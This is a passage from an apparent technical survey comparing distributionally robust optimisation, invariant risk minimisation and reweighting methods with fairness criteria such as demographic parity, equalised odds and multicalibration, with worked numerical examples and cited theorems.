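Here D measures how well a classifier can tell training inputs from target inputs, and q(θ) is the share of target examples that the model gets right through misaligned features. DANN trains a representation that makes the two sets hard to tell apart, which lowers D, one of the two terms that limit c(θ). The theorem assumes that every target example has a training counterpart with the same intended features, such as a photograph of a dolphin for a sketch of one. The proof then assumes that the model is right for good reasons equally often in both datasets. But the proportions can differ even when every picture has a counterpart, so the problem with the rare turtle arises here too. In experiments on artificial data and on handwritten zeros and ones, the training error plus c(θ) was often closer to the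 test error than the training error plus D was.

Reweighting requires the most extra assumptions. The appendix inserts a weight into the worst-case formula and lists six conditions for turning this into a weighted form of ERM. One is that the loss must be convex in the model's parameters, which rules out separate valleys where training could get stuck, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Another condition forbids giving weight to examples that the training distribution cannot produce, which conflicts with the starting point of the bound. If the shell and the water always agree in the training distribution, no reweighting of it contains a turtle on sand, so the rule based on water looks as good as the rule based on shells under every weighting. Reweighting can help only if the training data include exceptions, like the 5 in 100 tortoise pictures that show water.

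### What the bound takes for granted

The most demanding requirement is that someone must already know which features are misaligned. Without that knowledge, nobody can compute c(θ) or generate the altered images in M(x). Wang, Huang and colleagues call the requirement unavoidable, because nobody can tell from the data alone which rule people would prefer. A partial list is risky. Suppose a developer lists the background but doesn't notice that the photographer who took most of the turtle pictures left a watermark on them. A model that relies on the watermark has c(θ) = 0, so the bound on its error is too low.

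The bound also assumes that the model follows at least one of the two rules on every example it gets right. A network that adds up weak evidence from the shell and the water may follow neither. The analysis covers one source of misaligned features and leaves the case of several sources to later work.

The worst-case formula also assumes that altering the misaligned features never changes the correct answer. This is reasonable for backgrounds but less clearly so for texture, because a large enough change to an animal's texture changes which animal it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks strong, but argue that without it an alteration could replace a dog's body with a dolphin's, and even a person might not know what to call the result.

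They also built a method that combines worst-case augmentation with an adversarial second model. It alters the frequencies in an image, which doesn't require a list of misaligned features for each dataset. On four image classification tests, its average accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary network. The second model alone also reached 64.5%, to one decimal place, so the experiment provides little evidence that combining the schemes helps.

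### Distributionally robust optimisation

DRO starts from a set of distributions instead of a list of features:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

The maximum is the model's expected loss on the worst distribution Q in the uncertainty set 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, the formula reduces to ERM. If 𝒬 contains the target distribution, the expected loss on that distribution cannot exceed the maximum. This guarantee follows from the definition. It avoids the gap in the 2022 bound because the developer has to state, by choosing 𝒬, how the target data may change. That choice requires knowledge from outside the data.

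Suppose that 𝒬 contains every distribution within a certain f-divergence of the training distribution. The f-divergences, which include the KL divergence, compare two distributions through the ratio r of their probabilities. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, rewrite the expected loss under Q as an average over the training distribution with weights r. On a sample, the opponent's problem becomes

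$$\max_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i=1,\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i)\le\rho$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ρ is the size of the set. In this formula f is not the model but a convex function with f(1) = 0, so leaving all the weights equal costs nothing. The result is sample reweighting. For example, take the earlier model with a loss of 0.1 on 95 majority examples and 2.0 on 5 minority examples. With f(r) = (r − 1)² and ρ = 0.5, the worst weights are about 0.84 for each majority example and 4.08 for each minority example, and the average loss rises from 0.195 to 0.49. The calculation uses no group labels. The minority gets more weight only because its losses are higher.

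A different choice of 𝒬 moves the examples instead. Optimal transport theory measures the distance between two distributions by the cost of moving probability from one to the other. An infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution that the opponent can reach by moving each example, or each fraction of one, by at most ε. If labels stay fixed, the opponent does most damage by sending each example to the point within reach where the loss is highest. Therefore

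$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ =\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x':\,\mathrm{dist}(x',x_i)\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x';\theta),y_i\big)$$

where Pₙ is the distribution that gives each of the n training examples equal probability. The right-hand side is worst-case augmentation. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, express the same restriction as a transport cost that is zero within ε and infinite beyond it. If the cost is instead zero for changes of background and infinite for all other changes, DRO gives the worst-case formula from the 2022 bound.

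The infinity in the name matters because an ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement, so the opponent can leave 99 examples alone and move one a long way. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) show in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* that, for a linear score, such a ball adds a penalty on the size of the weights. For example, if the average squared distance moved may be at most 0.01, the opponent can lower the average of the score 3a − 2b by up to √0.01 × √(3² + 2²), or about 0.36.

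The remaining case uses groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the training data are a mixture of known groups, and let 𝒬 contain every possible mixture of them. A weighted average of the groups' losses can't exceed the highest of them, so the worst mixture consists of a single group. This gives group DRO:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

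Here P_g is the distribution of group g. Sagawa and colleagues form the groups by combining the label with a spurious feature. In their Waterbirds dataset, which places photographs of birds on new backgrounds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training examples. During training, the algorithm gradually shifts weight towards the worst group by multiplying each group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.13 and 0.87. The developer needs group labels for the training data, but the finished model doesn't use them.

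### Recent work on combined sets

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, built a set that lets the opponent first reweight the training examples and then move them, with a single limit covering both steps. The opponent can therefore introduce images that the training data lack, which an f-divergence ball rules out, and make turtles on sand more common, which a ball of small movements rules out. Adding this method to existing defences improved accuracy against a strong set of attacks by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

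They also write TRADES as a DRO problem, following earlier work. Each example carries a second copy of the original image, which the opponent may not alter, so the loss can compare the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. This fixes one of the mismatches in Liu and colleagues' formula, but does so by moving the extra term into the loss. Adversarial logit pairing still doesn't fit exactly, because the opponent in DRO maximises the whole training loss, while the attack in that method leaves out the pairing term.

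Birrell and Shen proved in March 2026 that DRO with these sets generalises from a sample. Their theorem compares the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n training examples with the lowest achievable on the full distribution. After an allowance for the complexity of the models, the probability that the two differ by more than t in a given direction is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^{2}}{\beta^{2}}\right)$$

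where β is the highest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, β = 1 and t = 0.02, this is about 0.03%. A similar but more complicated guarantee covers the combined set, for classification only. These results give adversarial training a shared theorem with and without reweighting, which is more than a shared template. They assume that the developer has chosen the right set, and they do not show that training will find the best model.

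### What DRO leaves out

DRO limits the worst-case loss, but it does not make decisions or representations independent of an attribute. Suppose that 60% of applicants in one group are qualified and 20% in another. A perfect classifier has zero loss in both groups, so it is optimal under group DRO. But it accepts 60% of one group and 20% of the other, which violates demographic parity.

Group DRO doesn't guarantee equalised odds either. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified. If a model's only errors are rejecting 10 qualified applicants in the first group and accepting 10 unqualified applicants in the second, both groups have an error rate of 10%, but a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of acceptance in the first group and 100% in the second. Some fairness criteria do fit DRO, such as individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar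 people.

DRO doesn't produce domain-adversarial training because that method aims at independence. Both formulas combine a minimum with a maximum, but in DRO the maximum is over data distributions and the loss measures task performance, whereas in domain-adversarial training the maximum is over the second model's parameters. A min-max problem could be defined broadly enough to include both, but a theorem about sets of data distributions would not automatically apply to it.

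DRO can also guard against the wrong changes. Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* that the usual transport-based sets let the opponent alter each example separately. In biology, a laboratory's equipment may shift every measurement in a batch in the same way. The usual set includes that shared shift, but also many combinations of unrelated shifts that the equipment would never cause. Farnia and colleagues therefore changed the transport cost to favour alterations that follow a common pattern across examples.

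### When reweighting changes nothing

For classification, DRO with an f-divergence ball can select the same model as ERM. Hu and colleagues proved this first for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The opponent can raise the error only by shifting weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case error depends only on how many answers are wrong.

Classifiers A and B each label 95 majority and 5 minority examples. A gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. B makes 9 mistakes on the majority and 1 on the minority. With the same f and ρ as before, the worst-case error is about 0.20 for A and 0.31 for B, so DRO chooses A, as ERM does, despite A's errors on the minority. Group DRO would choose B, because the error rate on its worst group is 20%, compared with 100% for A.

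Developers usually train with a smoother loss, but the problem remains. Hu and colleagues proved that DRO with common losses, unlimited data and no restriction on the model has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and models that output a single score, every point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM could settle with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but not necessarily more robust.

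Their remedy was to restrict the opponent so that all examples in a group receive the same weight. The theorems then no longer apply. Users divide the data into groups that they expect to become more or less common, so this remedy also depends on prior knowledge. On the Adult dataset of census records, the worst-case error under shifts in group frequency was 30.4% for both ERM and unrestricted DRO, but 19.1% for the grouped version. Ordinary error rose from 15.3% with ERM to 18.7% with the grouped version.

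A separate problem affects large networks that fit all their training data. As Sagawa and colleagues observe, a model with zero loss on every training example has zero loss on every group, so it is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. It can still do badly on new examples from a small group. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that reweighted training can end at the same model as ERM, even though many models fit the data perfectly.

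A linear model with three parameters shows why. Suppose all three start at zero and training uses the squared loss. The inputs are (1, 0, 0), with target 1, and (0, 1, 0), with target 2. The first example changes only the first parameter, the second example changes only the second parameter, and nothing changes the third, so training ends at (1, 2, 0). Giving the second example 100 times the weight makes the model fit it sooner but doesn't change the result. More generally, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every target. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six handwritten digits and 784 parameters, where ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

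For very wide networks with the squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted and ERM models provably become arbitrarily close as the width grows. Linear classifiers with the usual logistic loss behave similarly: their parameters keep growing, but the decision boundary settles where it is farthest from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies do not move this boundary.

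These theorems assume very long training, weights that settle at positive values, and a linear or extremely wide model. Real networks don't always behave as the theorems predict. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO was more accurate than ERM on the worst group even when both fitted all the training data.

The most direct reply is strong regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. If the model cannot fit every example, the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. With early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across three applications. Consistent with this, Zhai and colleagues proved that the model stays close to the ERM solution unless regularisation noticeably worsens its fit to the training data. But they also cite benchmarks of real applications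 in which reweighting with early stopping did not significantly improve results.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues still fitted the training data perfectly, but changed the loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin z, which is the distance by which the model gets an example right. Multiplying e⁻ᶻ by 10 has the same effect as reducing z by 2.3, which hardly matters once the margins are huge. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as dividing z by 10, which matters however large the margin is. In a simplified setting with one rare class, they proved that the test error with a weighted loss of this kind approaches zero as the data grow, while the boundary reached with the logistic loss has an error of at least one in eight. The weight in that proof is roughly the cube of the imbalance, so a class that is 10 times rarer gets about 1,000 times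 the weight. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy, the standard loss, by up to 9% in test accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues also recommend data augmentation and pretraining. In their analysis, the trained model depends on the training inputs, which augmentation changes, and the starting parameters, which pretraining changes. Worst-case augmentation also changes the inputs, so their negative result for large networks that fit all their data does not cover it. The result does cover reweighting, even though DRO derives both methods from the same formula.

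## Are fairness and robustness to changed data the same problem?

Fairness and robustness to changed data have most in common when they require a decision or representation to be independent of some attribute, a requirement that DRO does not cover. Researchers in both fields divide the data into groups and require some statistic to be the same in every group. Their equations match closely, and one theorem about the trade-offs of these requirements holds in both fields. The fields differ in how researchers can tell which statistic is the right one.

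### A dictionary between the fields

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, match concepts in domain generalisation to concepts in fairness. Each example has an input x, a true outcome y and a group e. The group is a domain (or "environment") in domain generalisation and a sensitive attribute in fairness. The model turns x into a representation Φ(x), which may be a single score, and then into a decision ŷ.

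Demographic parity requires a model to accept the same share of each group, even if 60 of 100 applicants are qualified in one group and 30 of 100 in the other. This means P(ŷ = 1 | e) must not depend on the group e. The counterpart in robustness to changed data is marginal alignment, which gives the representations from all domains the same distribution, as in DANN. Aligning the two groups' representations in this way ensures demographic parity, because any decision based on them then has the same distribution in both groups.

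Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome, so P(ŷ = 1 | y, e) must not depend on e. Its counterpart in robustness to changed data is label-conditional alignment, which compares photographs of turtles with sketches of turtles, and likewise for tortoises.

Group sufficiency swaps the roles of outcome and prediction. It requires E[y | Φ(x), e] not to depend on e. Two applicants who both score 0.7 should be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their groups. Its counterpart is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019.

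| What must match across groups | Fairness | Domain generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Demographic parity | Marginal alignment (DANN) |
| Decisions, among examples with the same outcome | Equalised odds | Label-conditional alignment (conditional DANN) |
| Outcomes, among examples with the same representation | Group sufficiency | IRM |
| Average loss | Fairness risk measures | Risk extrapolation |

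Fairness researchers, including Edwards and Storkey, took the alignment methods from domain adaptation, so those rows show borrowing rather than convergence. The match between group sufficiency and IRM is better evidence that the fields converged, because fairness researchers reached the criterion by asking whether a risk score means the same thing for everyone, while IRM came out of work on causal inference. Arjovsky and colleagues briefly discussed using groups of people as environments but did not say which fairness criterion would result. Creager and colleagues pointed out that, when the representation is a single score, the IRM penalty reduces the violation of group sufficiency.

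### Invariant risk minimisation

A dataset of coloured digits illustrates the problem IRM is meant to solve. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. ERM pools the training images, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the resulting model relies on colour and its test accuracy is 13.8%.

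The constraint rules colour out. A red digit has a 90% chance of belonging to one class in the first environment and an 80% chance in the second, so the same representation implies different outcomes. Shape implies a 75% chance in both. IRM turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a multiplier on the model's outputs, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much a small change in w could reduce the loss in environment e. A model that relies on colour and is 85% confident is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. IRM reached 65.5% on the test images. Whether it works on other data depends partly on the causal relationships that produced the data.

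Invariant risk minimization does not fit easily into Liu and colleagues' three schemes, which counts against their template. It adds a new term to empirical risk minimization, but uses no second model, altered input or example weights.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

IRM requires each example to be labelled with the environment it came from. Fairness researchers had already faced the problem of missing labels, because developers often cannot collect sensitive attributes for legal or ethical reasons. Several research groups had responded by searching for the division of the data on which a model does worst. Creager and colleagues applied the idea to domain generalisation.

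Their method first trains an ordinary reference model. It then holds that model fixed and gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, choosing the probabilities to maximize the IRM penalty. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO on the inferred environments.

If the reference model uses only colour, the worst division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Red then indicates opposite classes in the two environments. The probability of a class given red differs by 1 between them, compared with 0.1 between the original environments, so training pushes the new model much harder to ignore colour. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, higher than IRM's accuracy with the original environments.

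On Waterbirds, environment inference raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. Creager and colleagues also altered the Adult census data so that the correlation of race and sex with income reversed between training and test. Test accuracy was 31.1% with ERM and 61.3% with adversarially reweighted learning. Environment inference, a method for changed data, reached 78.8% on this problem about sensitive groups.

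The method needs a reference model that makes the mistake being corrected. When fewer than 10% of the digit labels were wrong, ERM learned shape instead of colour, and environment inference failed. On a collection of online comments, environment inference raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the reference model selected by tuning gave every comment the same prediction. The inferred environments were therefore just the two labels, toxic and not toxic. The tuning also used worst-group accuracy on validation data, which can't be measured without group labels. The idea did transfer between fields, but it reduced the need for labels less than the method's description suggests.

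### One procedure for both aims

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, proved that a single training procedure can be both accurate in new domains and fair to new groups. Their procedure discards representations before it looks for an accurate model. Let u be any readout from the representation, such as a weighted sum of its numbers. A representation survives only if, for every u, these two averages are the same in all training environments:

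$$\mathbb E_e\big[u(\Phi(x))\,y\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_e\big[u(\Phi(x))^2\big]$$

Among the remaining candidates, the procedure picks the representation and readout with the lowest squared error. It works if the training environments are diverse enough that any representation whose averages vary anywhere also varies detectably among them. Under that condition, no method has a lower worst-case error on unseen environments over the class of problems Li and Zhang study. ERM and group DRO do worse by at least a constant times the strength of the spurious correlations. If the readouts are also rich enough, the predictions are calibrated in every environment, including unseen ones. For example, among cases with a prediction of 0.7, the average outcome is 0.7.

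The guarantee does not cover the hardest case, in which average outcomes differ between environments. If u can be a constant, the first average is proportional to the average outcome, so a representation can be kept only if every environment has the same average outcome. The linear version of the procedure assumes that outcomes average zero in each training environment. Li and Zhang note that equal averages are a common assumption in domain adaptation. However, much of the dispute about fairness concerns groups whose recorded outcomes differ, and hiding e has a drawback in those cases.

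### The price of hiding the group

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum for that price. The base rate of a group is the share of its members with y = 1. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

$$\mathrm{err}_0+\mathrm{err}_1\ \ge\ \big|P(y=1\mid e=0)-P(y=1\mid e=1)\big|$$

If two groups have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, meaning that 60% of one and 30% of the other are qualified, a classifier that accepts the same share p of each must have error rates that add up to at least 0.3. It must be wrong about at least |0.6 − p| of the first group and at least |0.3 − p| of the second, and these two distances add up to at least 0.3 for any p.

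A classifier can reach this minimum by accepting all the qualified applicants in both groups plus 30 unqualified ones from the second group, which gives error rates of 0 and 0.3. It can also accept only half of the qualified applicants in the first group, which gives error rates of 0.3 and 0. However the errors are divided, at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or higher. Overall accuracy can be high despite this. If the second group makes up 10% of applicants and all the errors are in that group, the overall error rate is only 3%.

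Relaxing demographic parity lowers the minimum sum of the errors by the same amount. If acceptance rates may differ by 0.1, the errors must add up to at least 0.2. Zhao and Gordon proved a similar result for representations: the more the two groups' representations differ, the lower the minimum.

They tested the trade-off on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned over $50,000. They used domain-adversarial training to hide gender, with increasing weights λ:

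| Weight λ | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Most of the difference disappeared with few extra errors, while the last step added many errors and barely reduced the difference further. The results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain this pattern. At λ = 5 it requires the errors to add up to at least 0.165, and even the ordinary network's total was well above that. The extra errors at λ = 50 probably came from the training method.

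The proof doesn't depend on what the groups are, so it also applies to a source domain and a target domain. Suppose 60% of scans show pneumonia at one hospital and 30% at another. If the representation contains no information about which hospital a scan came from, the classifier will predict pneumonia for the same share of scans at both, and the two error rates will again add up to at least 0.3.

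Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, published the result for domains in a different form:

$$\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(y_S,y_T)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

The subscripts stand for source and target, Z is the representation, and d_JS is a distance between distributions based on the KL divergence. The bound holds when the labels differ by at least as much as the representations. With the same base rates as before and identical representations, the bound is about 0.03, so the fairness paper's version is about nine times stronger here.

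The minimum has different consequences in the two fields. A fairness researcher usually has outcomes for both groups and can see how many errors each group gets. In domain adaptation, training on the labelled source examples pushes the source error towards zero, so the whole 0.3 falls on the target domain, which is the one the developer cares about. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

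When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theorem gives reason to expect this fall, but other distortions of the representation could also cause it.

One such distortion can occur even when base rates are equal. In one constructed example, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with y = 1 in the upper half, and the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with y = 1 in the lower half. Predicting y = 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for every input in both domains. But a representation that shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly and gives every point opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier that uses this representation and is right on one domain is wrong on the other. The same could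 happen to two groups of applicants with equal base rates, and demographic parity would still hold.

Researchers in both fields responded by aligning examples within each class. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) aligned sensitive groups this way, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) aligned domains. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates, so conditional alignment does not force the same minimum error. It is harder in domain adaptation, however, because the target examples have no labels to condition on.

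### How much accuracy and invariance can coexist

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, described the limits for all representations at once. They place each representation Z at a point with two coordinates. One is I(y;Z), the amount of information that Z contains about the outcome, and the other is I(e;Z), the amount it contains about the attribute to be hidden. A developer wants the first to be high and the second to be zero. If the input determines both y and e, and both have two values, the best that a representation can do while revealing nothing about e is

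$$\max_{Z:\,I(e;Z)=0} I(y;Z)\ =\ H(y)-\Delta\cdot H(e)$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and Δ is the difference in base rates. For two equal-sized groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, H(y) is 0.99, H(e) is 1 and Δ is 0.3, so the representation can keep at most 0.69 of the 0.99 bits about who is qualified.

Dividing 100 applicants from each group into three bins reaches this limit. One bin holds 30 qualified applicants from each group, and another holds 40 unqualified applicants from each. The third holds the remaining 30 from each group, who are all qualified in one group and all unqualified in the other. Every bin contains equal numbers from both groups, so a person's bin reveals nothing about their group. The bin does reveal whether the person is qualified, except in the mixed bin, where the two outcomes are equally likely. That bin holds 30% of the people, and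 the one bit of uncertainty about each of them accounts for the 0.3 bits lost. A classifier has to accept or reject the whole mixed bin, so it gets one group's 30 members wrong, which equals Zhao and Gordon's minimum.

At the opposite extreme, a representation that keeps all the information about y must contain I(e;y) bits about e, which is only 0.07 bits in the example. Removing all information about e loses more than four times that much information about y. Developers can also achieve any trade-off between those of two representations by randomly choosing which one to use for each person.

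The theorem has a practical use as well. A representation is certainly not the best available if

$$\frac{I(e;Z)}{I(e;y)}+\frac{H(y\mid Z)}{\Delta\cdot H(e)}>1$$

where H(y|Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Z is known. Suppose a representation reveals 0.05 bits about the group and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The sum is about 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42, so another representation could reveal less about the group without losing accuracy, or be more accurate without revealing more. The developer can estimate all of these quantities from data.

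For numerical outcomes and squared error, the paper gives an exact formula for the whole frontier when the features are Gaussian. For example, if y and e have a correlation of 0.5, a representation that hides e can explain at most 75% of the variation in y. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) derived formulas for near-optimal representations within a flexible class of functions, assuming approximate normality. They also warn that maximising a second model's squared error does not guarantee independence. The usual domain-adversarial methods may therefore stop short of the limit.

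The limit is the same whether the attribute e is a sensitive group, a domain or a private fact that an attacker wants to infer. This is the strongest shared theorem in the comparison. Unlike Chamon and Ribeiro's result on sample sizes, it gives researchers in each field a specific result, the minimum loss of accuracy for a given amount of invariance. But it covers only independence from e, the top row of the dictionary. Equalised odds and group sufficiency don't require any minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies both.

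### Individual fairness and adversarial robustness

A group criterion can permit strange treatment of individuals. A model could satisfy demographic parity by accepting the best candidates from one group and random candidates from the other. Individual fairness instead requires similar treatment of similar people:

$$D\big(f(v),f(v')\big)\ \le\ L\cdot d(v,v')\qquad\text{for all people } v,v'$$

The distance d measures how different two people are in relevant respects, D measures the difference between the model's outputs for them, and L limits how fast the output may change. If d measured changes to pixels, this would be a robustness condition on images. The two aims are close enough to share methods, but they are not quite identical. Adversarial training lowers the loss near each training example, whereas individual fairness limits the difference between any two outputs.

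*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) makes a model individually fair using randomised smoothing, an adversarial defence that averages the model's outputs over random noise in the input. The noise is shaped to fit the chosen distance. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2020) applies worst-case augmentation to personal records, using a distance that counts changes related to gender or race as small. This method fills a gap in the scheme of Liu and colleagues' survey, which had no method that seeks the worst case for outcome discrimination.

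Choosing the distance is hard because if one fact about a person had been different, others would have been too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) gives an example with three variables. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, education equals gender plus individual talent, and income equals gender plus twice education plus another individual factor. A man with education 1 and income 1 therefore has a talent of 0 and an other factor of −2. A woman with the same individual factors would have education 0 and income −2. These two people are 4 units apart when the differences in education and income are added, but people count as similar in the example only if they are within 0.1 units of each other.

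Ehyaei and colleagues therefore require the distance between such "twins" to be zero. Setting ε = 0 in the worst-case formula then no longer gives ERM, because the opponent can still replace a person with a twin at zero distance. Standard DRO theorems also do not apply, because they assume that only identical points have a distance of zero. Ehyaei and colleagues proved replacements, including a guarantee that holds when the developer has to estimate the causal model from data.

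The same mathematics works well in both fields, but the distance raises different questions in each. Most people agree that a stop sign with faint noise added is still a stop sign, but they may not agree that an employer should treat the woman with education 0 and the man with education 1 as equals, even if they accept every equation in the model.

### Multicalibration and shifted populations

Multicalibration, an idea from fairness, solved a problem about changed data. Ordinary calibration requires predicted risks to match outcome rates across the whole population, so 70% of people with a predicted risk of 0.7 should have the outcome. A model can meet this requirement while overestimating risk for one subgroup and underestimating it for another. Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup in a large collection, where subgroups may overlap. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition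 that requires only that the average error be close to zero in each subgroup.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected these conditions to the standard statistical problem of estimating the average outcome in one population using data from another. The usual solution is propensity scoring, which weights each person in the data by how much more common similar people are in the target population. Calculating the weights requires data from the target population, and each new target needs new weights.

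Suppose that half of the source population is old, and that the outcome occurs in 20% of young people and 60% of old people. A model that predicts 0.4 for everyone has the right average in the source population. In a target population that is 90% old, the true average is 0.56, so the model's predictions are far too low on average. A model that is accurate within each age group predicts 0.2 for young people and 0.6 for old people. Its average in the target population is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, which is correct even if nobody knew the target population in advance.

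The general argument replaces subgroups with a class 𝒞 of weighting functions. Suppose that

$$\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\big[w(x)\,(y-f(x))\big]=0\qquad\text{for every } w\in\mathcal C$$

Averaging over a target population is the same as averaging over the source with the right propensity weights. If those weights belong to 𝒞, then by the formula, the model's average error in the target population is zero. If they don't, *HappyMap* (2023) explains that the estimate is still competitive with the best reweighting in the class. Kim and colleagues call this universal adaptability.

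*HappyMap* later extended the result from averages to predictions and measures of uncertainty, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extended it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of people. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibrated models have performed as well as propensity scoring in experiments, and often better, both overall and within subgroups.

This guarantee applies only if the relationship between x and y stays the same and just the mix of people changes. It would not protect the model that recognised hospitals by a metal token if the token came to mean something else. As with any reweighting, the source must also contain every kind of person in the target. Within those limits, making a model accurate for more subgroups also makes it reliable in more populations, and neither aim requires hiding which group a person belongs to.

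### What settles the choice of statistic

When base rates differ between groups, the three criteria in the dictionary conflict. Zhao and Gordon summarise two results for models that make mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive rate parity, which is group sufficiency applied to the classifier's decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found the same conflict between equalised odds and calibrated probabilities.

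Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. In the group with a base rate of 0.6, it accepts 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people out of every 100 applicants, so 86% of those accepted are qualified. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it accepts 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people out of every 100, so only 63% of those accepted are qualified. An employer who learns this has a reason to trust acceptances from the second group less. The model could raise the second group's 63% to 86% by accepting only 4 of its 70 unqualified applicants, but then an unqualified person would have a 20% chance of acceptance in the first group and a 6% chance in the second.

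Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria when groups have different base rates. If scores have the same distribution in two groups, and each score implies the same chance of being qualified in both groups, the groups must have the same base rate. A model that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds despite different base rates must accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions don't help distinguish between them.

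The same arithmetic applies to domains, so marginal alignment, label-conditional alignment and the IRM constraint conflict when label proportions differ. But the developer wants accuracy in the new domain and uses these conditions only to get it. Choosing among them before deployment requires assumptions about how the domains differ, including which variables cause which. Once labelled data from the new hospital arrive, the developer can measure which model makes fewer mistakes.

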